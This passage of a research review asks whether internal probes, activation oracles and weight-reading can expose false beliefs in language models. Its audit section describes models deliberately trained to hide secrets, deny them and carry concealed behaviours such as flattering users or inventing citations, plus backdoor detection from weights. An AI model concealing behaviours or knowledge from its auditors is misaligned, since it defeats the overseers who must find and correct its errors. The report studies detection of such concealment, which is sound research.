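Truth probes may also fail on realistic text. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell and got nearly the same results. For Llama 2 7B, the best probes classified 83% of simple statements correctly. But many of the false statements were easy to spot, such as one about zebras flying, because a program had put random wrong words into fixed sentences. For OPT-6.7B, probes at one layer were right about 71% of the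 time on such statements and 60% on sentences the model had written itself. Choosing a better cut-off raised the 60% to 67%. Servedio and colleagues then built more realistic test sets and again found that probes had difficulty with text written by the models, which is the kind of text that developers searching for latent errors would mostly apply them to.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through internal states may depend on context, so that the right prompt could elicit it. Gekhman and colleagues couldn't test this with their 1,000 samples because they used a single wording of each question. Asking who built the B58 bus, for example, might have steered Gemma away from the BMW engine. Calderon and colleagues also consider it an open question how reliably internal methods show that a model has encoded a fact.

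The experiment still shows that a model can represent a right answer that its outputs almost never contain under a given prompt. It remains unknown how many of those answers no prompt could bring out, or how large the gap is in much larger models.

### When the model represents a falsehood as true

All of this concerns correct knowledge that a model fails to express. False beliefs are harder to detect, because the internal states may match the wrong answer.

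Slocum and colleagues tested this with the false facts they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to each implanted claim and the real fact it replaced. On most subjects, the probe tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity. A developer using the probe to check this model's answers would therefore have approved many false claims and flagged correct ones.

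The probe gave similar results when the researchers put a false fact in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. The model often abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so a probe reading of "true" doesn't even show that a belief is stable. Slocum and colleagues trained six false facts into Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically about possible contradictions. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did almost nothing to expose the false facts. In one trace, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

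They then trained a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true facts and 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. It caught most of the false facts, but it missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that. These were also the most plausible false claims.

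This result gives only limited hope of finding natural errors. The researchers had labelled examples of false beliefs to train the probe on, but developers would have only the errors they had already found. The probe may also have relied partly on the style of the training documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A mistaken leaflet about medicines A and B might read like any other leaflet, and a claim that they are safe together is plausible.

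*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests why probes miss such errors. The researchers altered a model's internal states at different layers and observed how its answers changed. The parts that mattered for correct answers also mattered for errors that come from learned associations. They concluded that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. A model that learned a false claim would therefore recall it much as it recalls a true one.

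Probes are more useful when the model has worked out the right answer but doesn't give it. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a model with four billion weights gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe trained on other kinds of argument gave the right verdict in 63% of those cases. A probe might also catch a model that has the correct facts about A and B but combines them badly in its answer, if its internal states contain the correct conclusion.

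If a model believes a false claim, a probe can at most show that the model treats the claim as true, even when the answer doesn't state it. That raises s but not r, because someone must still check the claim against a reliable source.

### Audits of models with known secrets

Researchers have compared internal and black-box methods more directly by training models to hide something and then trying to find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. They trained all three to deny having this knowledge. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret.

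When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the most effective methods needed only black-box access, which included writing part of the text that the model continues. In one, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded over 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but nearly every method failed with the secret word.

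Reading internal states also helped the auditor, but less. One method, the logit lens, turns the states at a middle layer into the words the model would predict at that stage. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the states down into features that people can often interpret. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its internal states. In an earlier version of the experiment, internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the training data concerned little else. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation removed that advantage.

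A newer method uses one language model to describe another's internal states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer ordinary questions about internal states, such as what the secret word is. They used about a million training examples, in which the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions, classified text, or used a passage's internal states to predict the words before or after it. On Cywiński and colleagues' models, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the encoded instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier internal method 52%, both well below the 90% that black-box methods reached.

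An oracle may also appear to read more from a model's internal states than it does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it can reconstruct the prompt from those states and answer from the reconstructed text, as anyone who had read the prompt could. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts that weren't in the prompt. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, which included details such as each person's favourite food and sport. They then ran each model on a sentence containing only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. The oracle was right about 14% of the time with the three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

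The oracle therefore extracted some stored knowledge that wasn't requested in the prompt. But the biography models could answer over 80% of the same questions when asked directly. The oracle also tends to guess when it has little evidence, and its wrong answers look like its right ones. If a model isn't trying to hide an error, asking it directly is easier and more accurate than using the oracle.

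Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0%, the best result of any tool, when another model generated many varied openings for the trained version to continue as plain text.

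Tools that used internal states helped with only some of the models. Among models given the milder training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned it from example conversations. In the two groups given stronger training against confessing, success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Because the four groups are equally large, the gains and losses roughly cancel out overall.

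Tools that read internal states did better in some individual cases. For example, some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. In one of these models, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. It used the internal states to find a subject, then asked the model about it. Two black-box tools did about as well as activation oracles, with 15 successes each.

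Another hidden behaviour was that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, while behaving normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write many messages from imaginary users, because some of these users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated them. This method would probably work less well for the claim about A and B. The model often imagined Anthropic employees because its training included thousands of texts about the hidden behaviour, whereas one leaflet would have little influence on the users it imagines.

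These audits are an imperfect guide to latent errors. The researchers planted each secret through narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces, and the secrets were hard to find mostly because the models had been trained to conceal them. A model with a false belief usually states it as soon as someone asks the right question, but developers can't identify that question with better tools for overcoming concealment.

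### Someone still has to choose the input

Internal states exist only for inputs that someone runs. The developers in the medicine example could save every internal state from their 100,000 questions and still have none from the model processing A and B together. Several internal tools in *AuditBench* had a similar limitation, because they read the states from 50 general prompts and the hidden behaviour might not affect any of those states.

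The biography experiment suggests a partial exception, since a person's name alone brought some stored facts into the internal states. A question about medicine A might likewise produce states with traces of what the model has learned about B. But the developers would have to think of asking the oracle about B, in which case they could ask the model about B instead.

The formula for discovery shows how much a perfect probe could add. In the original example, developers discover the error once in five million outputs on average. If a probe revealed the false claim every time a prompt called for it, even when the model didn't use or state the claim, u would in effect rise from 1/2 to 1 and s from 4/5 to 1. The developers would then discover the error once in two million outputs. A tester who asks about A with B discovers it once in five outputs without any probe.

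## Can errors be found by reading the weights?

A model's weights contain everything it has learned, whether or not anyone has asked about it. As Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, the weights and the network's design together determine the model's behaviour on every possible input. In the medicine example, the false claim about A and B is therefore already somewhere in the weights.

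A method that could find it there would depend only on r, the chance that a checker recognises the claim as wrong.

### From numbers to claims

Developers can't look up "medicine A" in the weights as they would in a database, because a model stores each claim across many weights that also help to store other claims.

Suppose someone solved this problem and listed all 280 million facts estimated earlier for a model with 7 billion weights. The list would include the false claim about A and B, but it would look just like a true one. Checking every fact at five minutes each would take one person about 12,000 years. An automatic checker would be much faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the true claims, it would raise about 2.8 million false alarms.

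The list would also leave out errors that arise when a model combines correct facts, such as what A does to an enzyme and how the body clears B. Nobody could check every combination, since 280 million facts form about 39 quadrillion pairs. To find such an error in the weights, someone would have to work out both what facts the model holds and how it uses them.

### Where a fact is stored

Most attempts to locate facts in a language model concentrate on its feed-forward layers. These alternate with attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. A feed-forward layer works on each token's internal state separately. It multiplies the state, a list of numbers q, by one matrix of weights, removes most of the negative results, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix:

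output = Σ f(q · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Here kᵢ is one row of the first weight matrix, vᵢ is the matching set of weights from the second, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Some researchers compare this to a database, where each kᵢ is a key that responds to certain inputs and vᵢ is the value that the layer adds to the model's state when the key responds. Ideally, one key would respond to questions about combining A with other medicines, and its value would make the words "safe with B" more likely. *Locating and editing knowledge in LMs* explains this view for general readers, although its author is sceptical of the approach.

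Experiments suggest that storage is less tidy than this. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, taught four language models which actors had starred together in 1,000 invented films. They then ran hybrids of each model's original and newly trained versions, using the new weights for some tokens of a prompt and the old weights for the rest. Each prompt named one actor and asked for the co-star. Hybrids that used the new weights only at the actor's name and at the last token before the answer did almost as well as the fully retrained models. When the new weights were used everywhere except those two places, the hybrids got almost nothing right.

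A model can therefore retrieve a new fact either by adding it to its internal state while processing the actor's name or by looking it up just before answering. In some cases either was enough, while in others the model needed both. The late lookup relied on attention layers that had learned the form of the task and feed-forward layers near the end of the network that had learned the particular fact. So feed-forward layers seem to hold specific facts, but not as single entries that someone could read off.

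Nief and colleagues knew which facts they were looking for, had a copy of each model from before it learned those facts, and wrote prompts that required them. Developers have none of these advantages when looking for a false claim that nobody suspects.

### Giving the weights to a language model

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks directly, which they called weight-space programming. They gave the model the weights as rows of numbers and asked in plain language what each network did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks and with more attempts at each. The table compares the two models on four reading tasks.

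| Task | Size of Kundu's networks (weights) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the video game a network plays | 14,000 | Right for 4 of 4 networks | Right in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 28,000 | Right for 3 of 3 networks | Answered "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 attempts |
| Name the language a text model learned, from its middle layers | 7 million | Right in 6 of 6 attempts | Answered "English" in 15 of 15 attempts |
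| Pick the flatterer from two language models | 270 million | Right in 0 of 4 attempts | Right in 6 of 6 attempts |

Only one of the three text models had learned English. The other two had learned the programming language Python and Japanese in Latin letters. Yet in all 15 attempts, Claude correctly identified the part of the network that copies earlier text. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. Claude did well when it could calculate the answer from the weights, but it tended to give the most familiar answer when Kundu asked what data a network had learned from.

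The last row is the most relevant to language models in practical use. Guessing would get all six answers right only once in 64 tries, so Claude probably found a real difference in the weights. It had the models' vocabulary and a Python session for calculations. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only when it could also run the models on its own prompts and see which words they attended to. But both had only two options to choose from, and the question named the behaviour, whereas someone searching for an unknown false belief would have neither kind of help.

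### How guesses can look like reading

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 gets its answers from the weights or from general knowledge. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave Claude all the weights as text, but did not give it tools or the name of the dataset.

One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence, based on a real pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before, and Claude found the vehicle group in its new position. But it still named the classes in the usual order, so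 it labelled output 2 as a bird when it was an aeroplane. Its interpretation was wrong for every pair of classes it interpreted.

In another test, Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each block of weights, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8%, slightly worse than chance. Claude still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45% confidence. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with over 99% accuracy for a network trained on animal photographs. One of that classifier's features responds most strongly to trees, but Claude labelled the output that this feature promotes "frog".

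Claude's arithmetic was often good. For example, it worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Ahmed concludes that Claude calculates accurately at the edges of a network and fills in meanings from familiar datasets, but found no sign that it traces the calculation from input to output. Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed didn't test GPT-6 Astra. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also reports success in reading input layers, where the weights connect directly to something known, such as the squares of a game board.

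Filling gaps with familiar answers would be a serious weakness in a search for false beliefs. If Claude read the weights of the model in the medicine example, it might recognise that they link A and B, but not how. It might then describe the link from its own knowledge of the medicines. The developers would miss the error because the report, though correct about the medicines, would misdescribe what the model had learned.

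Claude and GPT-6 Astra also improved a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with GPT-6 Astra's edit and from 6.7% to 58.1% with Claude's best one. These gains are little evidence that facts can be read from weights, because the model had been getting stuck in loops and the edits made it more likely to finish its reasoning. Claude and GPT-6 Astra also had to run the model on practice problems to find the edits. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of work, found that models can write small control networks from scratch but can't yet repair language models without seriously damaging other abilities.

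Size is also a problem. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, so 7 billion weights would take about 18 billion tokens. At the price Kundu gives for Claude, reading them once would cost about $74,000, and no current model could take in that much text at once. Claude could use a Python session to work on the weights without printing them, but it would still have to decide which calculations to do.

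### Training a model to read weights

General-purpose models have had little training in reading weights, so Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model specifically for the task in *Weight Oracles*. The model had 3 billion weights, and the networks it read had the same basic design as language models but only about 2,000 weights each.

The reader first learned to predict a network's output from its weights and an input. When it had to do much of the calculation at once, its accuracy stalled at 45% because it used a shortcut that ignored most of the weights. Kabra and colleagues then divided the work into five steps, and in each the reader applied one set of weights while ordinary code did the rest. With this help, it predicted 99% of outputs correctly for networks it had not seen before. A language model can therefore learn to use raw weights accurately. But running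 a network is an easier way to get the same outputs, and simulating one still requires someone to choose the input.

In the second task, which didn't need an input, the reader learned to answer questions about oddities in the weights, such as whether a network had units that never respond. Kabra and colleagues trained it on networks with harmless defects, then tested it on networks with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They used the same measure as Tan and colleagues used for their error detectors, AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reader scored 0.93 on a standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types, including some designed to avoid detection.

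The reader's main advantage was that it worked on more kinds of backdoor. Within the mixture, a simpler statistical test did slightly better on standard backdoors, scoring 0.93 to the reader's 0.89. But when the trigger took a different route through the network, the test scored 0.52, close to guessing, while the reader scored 0.74.

At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. Feeding in all of a network's weights also becomes impractical beyond a few million.

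For factual errors, a bigger problem is that the reader looks for unusual weights. A standard backdoor gives one token unusual influence over the output, but a false claim about two medicines may leave nothing unusual in the weights, because training stores it the same way as a true claim.

### Reading what training changed

A change in the weights should be easier to interpret than a whole model, since it contains only what the latest training altered. Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method by Goel and colleagues, trains models to describe such changes in words. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) reports that methods of this kind have so far worked only in narrow areas and readily produce made-up descriptions of changes that contain no information.

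Chen and colleagues tried to read specific facts from changes to Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. They used the following procedure:

1. Choose a fact that the model can't give when asked, and train a copy on questions and answers about it until it can.
2. Save the difference between the copy's weights and the original weights.
3. Add this difference to another copy of the model, the reader, and ask it what it has just learned, without mentioning the subject.
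4. Train the reader to answer with the new fact, then remove the difference and repeat with another.

The training data covered 8,592 facts and the same number of behaviours. It also included empty and random changes, which taught the reader to indicate when there was nothing to describe.

Chen and colleagues then gave the reader 100 attempts to describe each of a set of changes it had not seen in training. Another language model judged at least one attempt correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. These low rates understate the information in the changes. On average, the reader gave the correct description about 13% more probability per token when it had the matching change than when it had a different one. Over a 20-token description, that makes the correct description about 12 times as probable. But a tester can use this signal only if they already have a description to try.

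This experiment comes closest so far to reading unknown facts from a fairly large model, but direct questions worked far better. The altered models could all answer questions about their new facts, because Chen and colleagues had discarded the facts that failed this test. The reader works without being given the subject, but it found only one fact in 50.

It also needs the weights from before and after the change. Developers could use a better version to check what a repair had altered, including any new errors. It would be less useful for finding a false claim that a model learned in its initial training, because the "before" weights would be random and the change would include everything the model had learned.

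### Calculating behaviour from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton developed their methods for low probability estimation, wants to use a model's weights to calculate how often it would produce a specified kind of output, rather than turn the weights into sentences. The calculation is meant to work even if no sample has ever contained such an output.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when an output meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one output in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is:

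10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

It would take about 10¹⁸ samples to observe this directly. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million samples, or 3 million in all.

Multiplying the probabilities of two conditions gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 1,000 mentions medicine A and one in 1,000 mentions medicine B. If the two are independent, one prompt in a million mentions both. But suppose B treats gout and many patients who take A have gout. Then 10% of the prompts that mention A might also mention B, and the true share would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. A method that multiplies probabilities therefore has to establish how the conditions are related.

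### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that calculation can always do at least as well as sampling. According to its matching sampling principle, every type of network has an estimator that works from the weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. In roughly the time it takes to run N samples, the estimator should reach an average squared error no larger than:

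(variance of the output) / N

This is the error from averaging N random samples. The estimator has to achieve it on average over many questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

It must also be "mechanistic", which means it mustn't assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a network takes strings of 30 binary digits, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator without an explanation for this result would change its estimate for only those 100 inputs, and put the average at 100 / 2³⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Similarly, a million clean traces would provide almost no evidence about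 untried prompts. To predict clean answers there too, the estimator would need an explanation found in the weights.

ARC aims only to match sampling on arbitrary networks, because some have no structure that a calculation could use. It expects to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Results for random networks

In May 2026, ARC researchers proved that calculation can estimate the average output of one type of network more efficiently than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Their method calculates how each layer changes the known distribution of the inputs, without running any input through the network. It tracks each unit's average, how much the units vary and how they vary together,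 as well as more complex statistics of the same kind, called cumulants.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε² in a network with n units per layer. The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor proportional to n if the number of layers is fixed and the required error is small enough.

In tests with 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of between 10 and 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling in wider networks.

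The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would have only a 1% chance of including such an event. The method outperformed every tested alternative for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

The networks with four hidden layers have only about 330,000 weights, which are random and so contain no knowledge. ARC's contest to improve the method, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, also uses random networks.

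### What is unsolved for trained networks

Training changes weights in a coordinated way, so a method that treats them as random can miss what the network has learned. Wu and colleagues think researchers will probably need a record of the training process to identify this structure. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but not a full solution, for a very wide network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the last set of weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving structure.

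Real prompts are also difficult to handle because developers know what users ask only from samples, whereas the random inputs in these experiments follow a known formula. ARC is willing to learn about prompts from samples as long as it analyses the model itself mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the prompts that way. ARC has done little detailed work on this so far.

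*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, raises a more basic objection. When the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama", nothing inside the network explains why the two words belong together. They appeared together in the training text, so any explanation of the network has to take this as given. But if an explanation can take anything as given, it could also start from "the model behaves well in tests", which is what needs explaining. The author saw no good way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given, or to stop the search for explanations from wasting effort on unimportant facts. According to the essay, ARC's researchers usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success, and the author thought the chance was much lower.

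In a 2026 reply to the essay, an ARC researcher wrote that the plan had become clearer. ARC now intends to explain everything a network computes while assuming only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. For example, it could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", a simple fact that takes up few weights. The claim that a model always behaves well wouldn't qualify, because it is nearly as complicated as the model itself. The researcher expects to be able to test this approach, but only after ARC can explain trained networks in simpler settings.

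Even if the plan succeeds, it won't separate true beliefs from false ones. The false claim that medicines A and B are safe together and a correct claim about two other medicines are both patterns the model has learned, like "Obama" following "Barack". A full explanation of the model would include both claims, and might predict how often the model will state each. To estimate how often the model says something false, ARC would also need a precisely defined detector of false statements, which would have the same gaps as any other checker.

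Cryptographic theory suggests that someone could hide a behaviour in a model so well that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal it, as *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains. Ordinary errors, however, aren't deliberately hidden.

### Factual errors in full-size models

None of these methods has found an unknown factual error in a full-size language model. The most accurate results come from networks with 2,000 to 330,000 weights, and most of these networks store no facts about the world. GPT-5.5 has an estimated 4.7 trillion weights, about 14 million times the upper figure. Size may not be the hardest part, though, since Claude found a real difference between two models with 270 million weights, and the reader in *Imprint Reader* worked with changes to a model with 14 billion. In both cases the researchers had made the search much easier by naming the behaviour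 or isolating the change that contained the fact.

The field is also very new. Takehi and colleagues published their results only a month ago, and within weeks another model had succeeded at a task that GPT-6 Astra failed. Reading weights could improve quickly, especially if developers train large models to do it. For now, it works best when someone already suspects a particular claim or behaviour, and asking the model about that suspicion usually takes less effort.
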